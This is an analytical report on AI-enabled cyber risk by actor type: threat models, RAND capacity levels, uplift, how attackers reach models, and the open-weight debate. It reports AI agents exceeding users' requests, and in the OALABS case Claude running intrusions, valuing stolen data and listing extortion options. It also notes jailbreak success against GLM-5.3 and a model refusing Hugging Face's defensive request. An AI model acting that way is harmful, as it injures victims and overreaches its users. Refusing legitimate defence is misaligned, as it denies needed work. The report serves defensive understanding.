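# AI-enabled cyber risk by type of actor: ordinary users, criminals and states

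## What a threat model is and who the actors are

AI-enabled cyber risk is the danger that AI models and agents will help people break into computer systems, steal from them or damage them. Its size depends a good deal on who those people are. Someone with no training, an extortion gang and a government's spies may all use similar software, but they have very different skills and resources and want different things.

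In this report, a model is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, including computer code. An agent is a model that can run software, see the results and choose its next step towards a goal. Scaffolding is the code, tools and stored notes around the model that let it carry out long tasks with little human input. A commercial agent comes with scaffolding built by its maker, but a skilled attacker may build their own, which is one reason two people can get very different results from the same model.

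A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do, what they can reach and how harm would follow. Security engineers use threat models because risk depends on the attacker. No one can judge whether an AI model could help someone attack a hospital without knowing who that person is. The practice comes from cybersecurity and national security, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum advises companies to write down their assumptions, including the tools, skills and money an attack requires, and to revise them as attackers change their habits.

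A threat model has no fixed list of parts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use three: the actor, the target and the vector, which is the sequence of events that turns a threat into harm. They reason that the target largely determines how strong the defences are, and that the actor and vector together determine the intent. They also assume that every attacker can make full use of the AI's capabilities. This simplifies their calculations but hides one of the main differences between actors, so it is better to treat access to AI as a separate part. The table fills in seven parts for two invented actors with an interest in the same hospital.

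| Part | A curious student | An intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person with no security training | A team working for a government |
| Intent | To find out whether the hospital's website is as weak as a friend says | To read a foreign minister's medical records without anyone noticing |
| Skill | Can describe a wish in plain words | Specialists in intrusion, languages and intelligence analysis |
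| Resources | A few evenings and pocket money | Months of salaried time, and equipment left over from earlier operations |
| Access to AI | A subscription to a commercial agent, with the provider's safeguards (its measures against misuse) in place | Several models, some of them running on the service's own machines |
| Target | The public website and anything the hospital has left exposed behind it | One patient's file, with staff and suppliers as possible ways to it |
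| Route to harm | The agent goes further than the student meant, and the booking system stops on a Monday morning | Nothing breaks; the government learns of an illness and uses it in a negotiation |

The student does harm by accident and without hiding it. A refusal from the agent, an up-to-date website or a worried parent might be enough to stop the student. None of these would delay the intelligence service for long, and the hospital might never learn that the service had been in its systems.

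The student's opening question is also a dual-use request, one that an attacker and a defender could both make in the same words. The hospital's own technician might ask the same agent to look for weak points in the same website in order to repair them. The two requests differ in intent and permission, and the provider of the model usually sees neither.

### The stages of an intrusion

The last row of the table leaves out much of the work involved in an intrusion. An intruder usually starts by finding targets, which means learning which organisations are worth attacking, what systems they run and who works there. The intruder then gets in, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. The first machine reached rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder moves through the network, gaining wider permissions on the way. After that, the intruder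 may take data, cause damage or do both. Spies normally only take data, while ransom gangs often copy files before locking them, which gives them two things to demand money for. Some attacks involve no intrusion at all, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding.

Analysts have several standard versions of this sequence. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a seven-stage version from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. For each kind of attack, the researchers look for the bottleneck, the stage where the attacker struggles most and the defender has the best chance of stopping the attack. Help from an AI at that stage can change whether the attack happens, while help at a stage that was already easy changes little.

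For the detail within each stage, most of the field relies on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, arranged by stage of attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it from observations of real attacks. A tactic is a short-term goal, such as gaining a first foothold, and a technique is a means of reaching it, as Strom, Applebaum and colleagues explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018). MITRE made the first version in 2013, for exercises in which one team of its staff imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. It published the catalogue in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. The release of October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for ordinary organisational networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), besides separate sections for phones and industrial control systems. (Papers from 2025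 speak of 14 tactics because MITRE split one of them, on evading defences, in April 2026.)

Murray and colleagues point out that real attackers do not follow the order in which ATT&CK lists its tactics, and that they repeat some and skip others. A list of techniques also does not identify the attacker, since many groups use the same ones. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, because some entries are things that administrators do every day, such as looking up a computer's network settings, and an alarm for each would overwhelm the people who have to respond.

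The catalogue's coverage of AI is also still incomplete. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mapped 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity onto ATT&CK and found no entry for an AI directing a whole attack by itself. The October release has since added several AI-related techniques and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

### The types of actor

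An ordinary user, such as the student, works alone, has no specialist security training and uses a commercial AI agent as sold. A lone operator also works alone, but has some technical skill and builds or adapts their own AI set-up. A criminal group is several people who attack for money, often dividing the work and buying services from one another. A state operator is a person or team that attacks for a government, directly or as a contractor.

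Hacktivists, who attack for a political or ideological cause, are harder to classify because motive defines them and their means vary. They can range from a teenager who joins a campaign for an afternoon to a disciplined team. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has described state groups that pose as activists and finds the two increasingly hard to tell apart, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*.

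How common each type of actor looks depends on what one counts. In the same ENISA figures, hacktivists accounted for 79% of attacks, attackers after money for 13% and spies for 7%. But most of the hacktivist attacks were traffic floods, and only 2% of those interrupted a service, so a count of incidents is a poor guide to harm. ENISA still named ideology as the main driver of incidents in November 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*. The likely attacker also changes with the target. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, classed 38% of the activity it recorded in 2025 as espionage and prepositioning (gaining access now for possible use later) and 30% as cybercrime, according to its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*. Murray and colleagues class hospitals with banks as rich in data and financially attractive, so the invented hospital should probably worry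 about a criminal group before the student or the spies.

### RAND's operational capacity levels

A defender who knows an actor's type still does not know how strong the attack will be. The usual scale for attack strength comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. With the help of experts, they sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the definitions unchanged. Each definition sets a rough upper limit on what an operation can do, based on the people, time and money in its row.

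| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
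| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
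| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

From the lowest level to the highest, the budget grows a millionfold and the labour roughly a hundred-thousandfold. RAND treats the levels as points on a continuum, with each level including everything below it. Insiders are at OC3 because of the access they already have, even though they have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate. The ordinary user falls below the top of OC1, which assumes a little professional knowledge. Hacktivists have no level of their own.

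The budgets in the table understate what a state can do, since an intelligence service that has already paid for its tools and footholds can reuse them at little extra cost. The levels also describe operations rather than actors, so a capable gang is running an OC2 operation when it sprays attacks at random. Murray and colleagues apply the scale to actors by labelling each with the highest level it can manage. That worked well enough while capacity depended on headcount, but AI weakens that link. The definitions compare an operation with what a human team of a certain size could do, so a lone operator whose agents did the work of ten professionals would be much of the way to OC3 without hiring anybody, though they would still lack a syndicate's infrastructure.

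### Three kinds of uplift

That change is an example of uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would without it. Uplift doesn't measure harm. If the student would have given up at the login page but reaches the appointment system with AI, the uplift is enormous, even though the damage might be only a lost morning. The consequences may be grave if the intelligence service gets the minister's file three weeks sooner, but the uplift is slight.

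Rodriguez and colleagues explain uplift as a reduction in what an attack requires. Attacks take time, labour and specialist knowledge, and are hard to repeat at scale, which has kept most people from attempting the difficult ones. As AI lowers these barriers, three things can happen. More people can attack, because the model supplies knowledge that they lack. Each person can carry out more attacks, because the work goes faster. And some attacks become possible that an actor could not have carried out before, even with unlimited hours. For instance, an agent that works without supervision could run around the clock against many organisations at once and adjust to each. Rodriguez and colleagues use nearly the same three categories, which they call capability uplift, throughput uplift and novel risks from autonomous systems. Murray and colleagues separate a better chance of success from a larger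 number of attacks, and add "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. They then combine such effects into estimates of yearly damage.

For ordinary users, the first kind is almost all that matters. They start with very little ability, but there are many of them, so even a small rise in what each can do could add up. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security background can now solve practice hacking problems that defeated both novices and technical users in 2025. Whether many ordinary users would want to attack anyone is a separate question, which is why intent has its own row in a threat model.

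A lone operator already knows how to attack something but is short of time, so the second kind matters more to them. With enough of it, they can take on jobs that used to need a team. For a criminal group, more attacks per person means more victims for the same payroll. The group will also care about the third kind where it makes it worthwhile to attack a large company whose defences used to make the effort unprofitable. Hacktivists gain least from volume, if the ENISA figures are a guide, since they already flood websites with a great many attacks, few of which interrupt anything. They would become more dangerous if AI helped them move from flooding websites to breaking into networks.

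State operators have little use for the first kind because they already have trained experts. The second kind still helps, because even states have to ration skilled people. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, which still leaves many possible targets untouched. The third kind deserves the most attention, because an attack that was impossible for a well-funded intelligence service was probably impossible for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum found that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly cover whether a model helps unskilled people or can carry out an attack on its own, and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. The Forum acknowledges that these attackers may get less immediate value from AI, but says they may also be able to do the most harm. It does not settle how to weigh a small gain for many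 novices against a gain that lets one actor carry out a single very large attack.

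## How each actor gets access to a capable model

Attackers need access to a capable model before AI can help them. The ways of getting access differ in price and required skill, but the more important differences for defence are how much the provider can see and whether a ban stops the user. A paying customer gives a name and card number to a company that can read their work and cut off their access. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine shares none of this with a provider and cannot be cut off. Stolen access, which is actively traded, falls between these two cases.

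### Subscriptions and paid APIs

A consumer subscription is the easiest route. It costs a flat monthly fee, and the user only has to describe what they want. The provider sees the account, the payment details, the requests and the replies, along with any files or results that the agent passes back to the model. This is often enough for the provider to refuse a request or ban the account, and a ban would probably end the curious student's project at the hospital. People with more at stake come back after a ban. Propagandists who used Claude hid their identities by masking their network addresses, using foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

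Even a provider that can read every message sees only part of an operation. Anthropic's investigators often spot a propaganda campaign while it is still being prepared, but they cannot see how the material is used after it leaves Claude. They should see more of an intrusion, because the result of each step goes back to the model.

Developers also sell access to their models through an API, which lets other people's software connect to the model. The customer receives an API key, a secret code that gives software access, and the key's owner is billed for the use. This route takes more skill because the customer has to write or adapt the scaffolding, although Anthropic notes that publicly available attack frameworks now supply much of it.

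Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, so the price rises with use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated attacks on a company network with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A run at that limit cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Real campaigns can be cheap too. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from late September 2026 and succeeded at about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on models from Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or roughly $50 per breach. The total is half of what RAND allows for an OC2 operation, the level of a single professional, though it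 excludes the hacker's own time.

A provider sees the same text through an API as through a subscription, but it may know less about the person using the model, because many API customers are businesses that pass on requests from their own users. If the provider bans such a business to stop an attacker, it cuts off all of that business's users, and the attacker can sign up with another business.

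### Stolen keys and hijacked sessions

An API key works for whoever holds it, and so does a session token, the code that keeps a user logged in after they enter a password. Anthropic reports that several criminal groups now break into systems only to steal these credentials, and it gives three reasons why they are worth stealing.

Thieves sell stolen credentials to brokers, who supply unofficial resellers. The resellers use each key until it runs out, then switch to another. Thieves can also run models on the stolen credentials themselves, and the owner pays for the use. When attackers broke into user accounts at the coding platform OpenCode in October 2026, they spent the users' money, and some people lost as much as $1,700, Forlini reports. The company said 1.4% of users were affected.

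Stolen keys also hide the attacker, because the provider's records show the owner's name. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing their own traffic with the owners'. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. An investigator tracing those attacks through the provider's records would have reached that victim first.

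Most of the keys on this market come from legitimate customers who exposed them by accident, for instance in public code or a phone app. Attackers steal others with malware or by breaking into a customer's network. Anthropic says that attackers took the keys in its cases from customers' systems and never from its own. Stealing keys takes some technical skill, but people with very little can buy them.

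The provider can still read everything a thief does with a stolen key, so this route is less private than it looks, but the account is in the owner's name, not the thief's. Cancelling the key interrupts the owner's business, and the thief moves on to another key. Sometimes the theft continues even after the victim resets a compromised account. In one scheme Anthropic found, malware stayed on the victim's computer, so the criminals received the new credentials.

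### Resellers and exposed models

Unofficial resellers sell access to well-known models at a discount. The customer needs no more skill than a subscriber does, and the model's provider never learns who the customer is. Providers can ban the accounts a reseller uses, but a reseller with a steady supply of stolen credentials can replace them.

People who buy access through resellers may also be robbed. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Attackers could then use the stolen accounts.

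Even an intermediary that looks honest can read everything that passes through it. *The Coding-Agent Trap*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet, describes a decoy that a researcher there set up to imitate an unprotected AI model. Someone added the decoy to a pool of "free" models. A stranger's coding agent then connected to it and sent its session history, the contents of files and a list of the tools on the computer. The decoy did no harm with this data, but a criminal in the same position could have read or altered the work. Ordinary users who look for cheap access are therefore more likely to become victims of this trade than attackers.

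The pool could exist because many organisations run models on their own servers and leave them open to the internet. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, says independent researchers have counted about 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries for one popular hosting program alone. Anyone who finds one can use it at the owner's expense. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking", a term that also covers the use of stolen keys. Techzine reports that one group spent January looking for exposed links between models and internal systems, through which an intruder could also reach the owner's files and databases.

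In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent designed to take over other people's exposed AI models and use them to direct whole attacks, with up to 100,000 actions and no human approval (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). Symantec's researchers captured the agent's instructions with a decoy during the summer. They point out that the owner of the hijacked model pays the bill, while the attacker stays anonymous and has no account for a provider to ban. They found no new techniques in the agent, but they think combining known ones in a single agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

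The capture proves that somebody built such an agent, but not that it works, because the decoy never ran the attacker's tools. Sysdig has some evidence that the idea is practical, having seen an attacker use exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool on 12 June 2026. If a hijacked model runs on its owner's server, no provider is monitoring it and only the owner can stop the misuse. Many owners presumably do not know that their server is open.

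### Open-weight models run privately

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. The developer has no account to ban and cannot withdraw the model. AISI notes that users can also remove the model's safeguards once they have downloaded it.

Open models are usually free to download, but running them costs money. The largest need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so a private user must buy or rent specialised equipment. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that open models may be harder to set up than closed ones of similar ability but cost less to use. AISI's figures also suggest that open models cost less to use. The simulated attack that cost $85 with Claude would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19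 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices for running the models on their own servers, so the cost of running a private copy may be quite different.

Use of an open-weight model can still be observed. Many people rent these models from a hosting company because that is easier than running their own copy, and the company can keep records and close accounts. To avoid being observed, an attacker has to run a private copy.

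### Restricted models

Some developers reserve their strongest cyber models for approved users, an arrangement known as trusted access. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. To get access, users mainly need a professional record that the developer will accept. The developer knows who each user is and can monitor what they do, and a ban is more likely to last because banned users can't rejoin through an open sign-up page.

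Attackers have therefore gone after the people and companies that already have access. Anthropic has seen groups target AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access schemes. One criminal known as GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models or the related Fable models during the eight months its report covers. However, the company is describing its own safeguards and can only count the misuse it noticed.

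Restricting access to a model keeps its capabilities scarce only until someone publishes another model with the same capabilities. In June 2026, security specialist Alex Stamos said only the two Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a software flaw into a fully autonomous attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). By November, anyone could download a model that performed about as well as one of the Mythos models in AISI's simulated attacks.

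### How far open-weight models trail in cyber tasks

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Its testers take a leading open-weight model, find the closed model that did equally well, and count the time between the two releases. In July 2026, they put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where the model had to carry out a long attack by itself, it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. One attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and nobody was defending the networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly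 underestimated the open models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got a similar answer in October by combining many tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at six to seven months. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160. Two closed models from April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, scored 162 and 165 respectively, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

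AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the most recent result, from December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the gap was about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

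A single figure can hide large differences between skills. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the earlier Kimi K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Estimates of general ability are not a good substitute for cyber estimates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best proprietary models, a shorter lag than in any of the cyber estimates.

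The gap between the best models and those anyone can download gives defenders time to prepare. AISI concluded in December that the gap had stayed about the same since July, but the downloadable models had still become more capable. An attacker needs only a model good enough for the target, even if better ones exist.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Anthropic has argued that open-weight models could put serious attack capability permanently beyond anyone's control. In a statement of July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such models may carry more risk than closed ones because they are very hard to safeguard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them after release. In September, the company published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks by itself.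 In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The paper concludes that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though it accepts that defenders can benefit too.

The main reply is an open letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. It first had 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Palantir (Fortune, 2026), and by 3 August it had more than 270. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. They also warn that closed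 models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

In July, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A closed model refused to help with the defence, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Supporters of open models can cite this case, which shows that a defender can need a model without strict safeguards at short notice. It is weaker evidence for publishing model weights, because a trusted access scheme that had already approved Hugging Face might have solved the problem.

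Both sides of the debate over open models have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and some critics have accused it of wanting to ban its competition, which Amodei denies. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. But commercial interest does not explain every position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter supporting open-weight models, although they mostly sell closed ones.

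The policy disagreement is also narrower than it appears. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and points out that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals. He wants compulsory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The signatories ask governments to avoid premature restrictions and favour protections tied to demonstrated harm. The two positions conflict when a test finds a model dangerous and its developer still wants to publish the weights.

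It is unclear whether open models benefit attackers or defenders more. The signatories assert that openness broadens defence but do not measure the effect. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will benefit more, but his main example is biology, where a defence against a new virus can take years. Software developers can sometimes fix a flaw within days, although the fix protects only the organisations that install it. A hospital with two technicians and a lot of old equipment will probably benefit from open models later than the criminals who attack it.

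The criminals and spies in Anthropic's cyber cases used Claude, a closed model with safeguards, and some of them did serious damage. This weakens any simple contrast between safe closed models and dangerous open ones. Because Claude is closed, Anthropic could notice the activity, ban the accounts and warn the victims. Nobody can do that for a private copy of an open-weight model, which is a loss even if defenders gain from open models in other ways. Published cases also lean towards closed models, because developers can't see misuse on private machines and so can't report it.

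### Likely routes for each type of actor

The table gives a judgement of each actor's likely routes, based on the cases above and on what each actor can afford. Hacktivists belong in whichever row fits their skills. State operators can also use a model that their own government controls. Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its armed forces and security services, in which case publishing or withholding weights would not affect that danger. States use commercial models too, and Anthropic's cases include a Russian espionage operation that ran on Claude.

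| Actor | Likely routes | Why | Effect of a provider's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Consumer subscription; occasionally a cheap reseller | Needs ready-made scaffolding and has little reason to hide | Usually ends the activity |
| Lone operator | Paid API; stolen keys; exposed models; open-weight models | Can build a set-up but has little money | Causes a delay while the operator finds another key or sets up a private model |
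| Criminal group | Keys taken from victims or bought from brokers; resellers; open-weight models | Already steals and trades credentials, and wants low costs and cover | Removes one account from a supply that the group can refill |
| State operator | Commercial accounts under false identities; open-weight models on its own machines; models its government controls | Can pay for several routes at once and values secrecy | Exposes part of an operation, which can continue on other models |

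## Ordinary users of commercial agents

An ordinary user can give a commercial agent a technical job in one sentence. Usually the job is harmless, such as sorting receipts or booking a holiday. But an agent that can write and run software can also break into systems, even for a user who could not do any of the steps alone. A few agents have broken into systems while working for users who had not asked them to.

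### How the user and the agent divide the work

When a user states little more than a goal, the agent has to work out everything needed to reach it. Suppose the curious student asks an agent whether the hospital's website is as weak as a friend says, and the agent complies. The table shows the agent's work, with examples of what a trained tester would probably notice and the student would not.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What a trained tester might notice |
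|---|---|---|
| Infer | Decide which machines count as "the website", what would count as weak and how far to go in finding out | Nobody has mentioned permission, and part of the site belongs to a supplier |
| Look up | Find out what software the site runs and which of its flaws are public | The site displays an old version number, but the hospital has already repaired the flaw |
| Write | Produce small programs that test for each flaw | One of the tests could stop the booking system |
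| Run | Start the programs, read the error messages and try again | The hospital's monitoring has begun to react |
| Check | Decide whether a test succeeded and explain the result in plain words | The "private" file that the agent found is a public leaflet |

The student's part is to set the goal, pay for the subscription and occasionally click to approve a step. The student can stop the agent at those steps, but this is little protection if the student cannot tell a harmless test from a dangerous one.

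The student's ignorance matters least where the agent can test its own work. The agent can check whether a password opens an account, and if its program returns an error, it can change the program and try again without help. Practice hacking problems, like those that RAND's novices solved, usually have definite answers that can be checked in this way. Users get stuck when the next step depends on judgement, or on facts that the agent can't look up. The student may not know whether a flaw is serious, what traces the tests have left or when to stop and tell the hospital. The agent will answer these questions if asked, but the student can't judge whether its answers are good.

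### The OALABS case

An unusually complete record of an attacker who worked this way became public in June 2026. A friend of the security researchers at OALABS discovered that an intruder was using the friend's server to attack other people, and copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. The folder contained full installations of two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Because the agents ran on the server, the folder also held their session logs, including the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. The material covered more than 1,000 sessions and detailed the breach of at least 14 companies, according to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

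The attacker relied mostly on Claude. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker's instructions were often vague, some only a couple of words long, and that Claude carried them out by itself. It researched the services a target had exposed to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed that it had got in and collected data and passwords. The researchers concluded that Claude supplied much of the structure and technical skill the attacker seemed to lack.

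After each break-in, Claude wrote a report, in the style of a professional security test, on how it had gained access, and estimated how many dollars the stolen data might bring in. In one session it ranked the victims by projected value.

The models rarely flagged the attacker's requests, recording fewer than one policy violation (a notice that a request had broken the provider's rules) per hundred sessions. Claude, running Opus 4.5, recorded nine, and Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recorded one. Most came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which the models often identified as a question a legitimate tester would have no reason to ask. These responses seldom stopped him for long, and he eventually got a list of options that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. OALABS points out that both models were at least a generation old by then,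 which may have made them more likely to help.

According to HEAL Security's summary of the case, the attacker took an encrypted wallet file from a system holding nearly 70 bitcoin and tried to recover the password using machines he had already broken into. But Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms that he sold any data or stole any money. He could have been paid without the logs recording it. It is also quite possible that he never found a buyer, since criminals who trade in stolen data need contacts and a reputation, which an agent cannot produce by writing code.

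His mistakes were basic. He ran the agents on a server whose owner copied everything. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. From these and other clues, the researchers believe that he is a young man in Addis Ababa. Claude could write an attack program for him, but he still had to know to keep his job applications separate from his crimes.

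Researchers found the case because of these same mistakes. A more careful person with no greater technical skill might have left nothing for them to find, so the case does not indicate how many such attackers there are. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of other logs.

### How well the attacker fits the ordinary-user model

The OALABS attacker gave instructions like an ordinary user, but he had stolen his Claude installation from a software developer, who had been using it to design websites and for other innocent projects. According to OALABS, the developer's server was compromised on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the attacker copied the entire server to a machine he controlled. His folder held several more stolen Claude installations in compressed archives, so he probably obtained them this way routinely.

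Like an ordinary user, the attacker relied on the maker's scaffolding instead of building his own. But he was closer to a lone operator in that he had stolen the agent, was looking for companies to rob and knew enough to work through other people's machines. The theft of the installation doesn't prove that he had real technical skill, because, according to the logs, Claude was used in that compromise too.

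He falls somewhere between the two types. The case is good evidence that a person can break into companies while leaving most of the technical work to a commercial agent. It is weaker evidence about paying subscribers, because a subscriber with ten policy violations could have lost their account, whereas in the OALABS case the web developer might have been the one banned.

The share of work that an agent does is also a poor way to tell a novice from an expert. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. But the person in charge had organised many copies of the agent into groups with their own assignments. The OALABS attacker also delegated most of his work, but contributed much less himself.

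A victim company that saw only a competent break-in might have suspected a professional team. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says that the sophistication of an operation is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

### Missing context on both sides

The OALABS attacker presented his work as an authorised security test. Thousands of professionals truthfully tell their agents the same thing every day. OALABS, recalling an earlier investigation of a ransomware gang's manual, remarks that often the only difference between a legitimate test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. The proof that a test is authorised is usually a contract between the tester and the client, which the model's provider never sees.

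The researchers ran into this problem themselves when they used Claude to build a program for sorting the attacker's logs, and the work raised several policy violations. The safeguards hindered the investigation, though they had done little to stop the attacker. The same problem is one reason safeguards miss such use. Stricter refusals would not necessarily help, and the OALABS researchers oppose them because they would frustrate defenders, while attackers could move to less restrictive models. Their editor, a reverse engineer, has often had to work around mistaken blocks and so has a personal interest in reducing them, but his point about attackers is sound wherever a good enough alternative exists.

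The provider got some useful context when the attacker asked about money. A request to find a flaw is dual-use, but a hired tester has no reason to ask how much the client's data would sell for. However, the attacker had already taken the data by then.

The user's problem is a lack of technical context. Suppose an agent examines 200 possible weaknesses in a website, of which four are real. It correctly reports all four, but it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 196, which makes about ten. The user receives 14 findings, and fewer than a third are true. A trained tester would try to reproduce each finding and discard the ones that failed. A novice sees 14 confident paragraphs in the same tone. (The numbers are invented, and an agent that retests its own findings would do better.)

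False findings do less harm to an attacker, who can try all 14 and needs only one to work. The ten false ones waste a little time and money. A shopkeeper who wants to know whether her own website is safe is worse off, because she may pay someone to repair flaws that do not exist, or the agent may miss a real flaw and wrongly report that the site is safe, and she has no way to question the result. Missing context therefore handicaps the honest novice more than the criminal one, at least until the criminal has to do something that a program cannot test. The OALABS attacker, for example, probably had no idea whether Claude's dollar estimates were realistic.

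### Harm without intent

A user who cannot follow what an agent is doing may not notice when it does something dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an inexperienced person with no wish to harm anyone experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working attack program, perhaps one that can spread between machines by itself.

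Traditional risk formulas handle this case badly because they multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any factor makes the whole product zero. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, instead add scores for the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. If the accidental inventor has hypothetical scores of 0 for threat and 0.9 for each of the others, multiplying gives 0, while a simple average gives 0.6. The nonzero score keeps the case from being overlooked, so the provider can investigate it.

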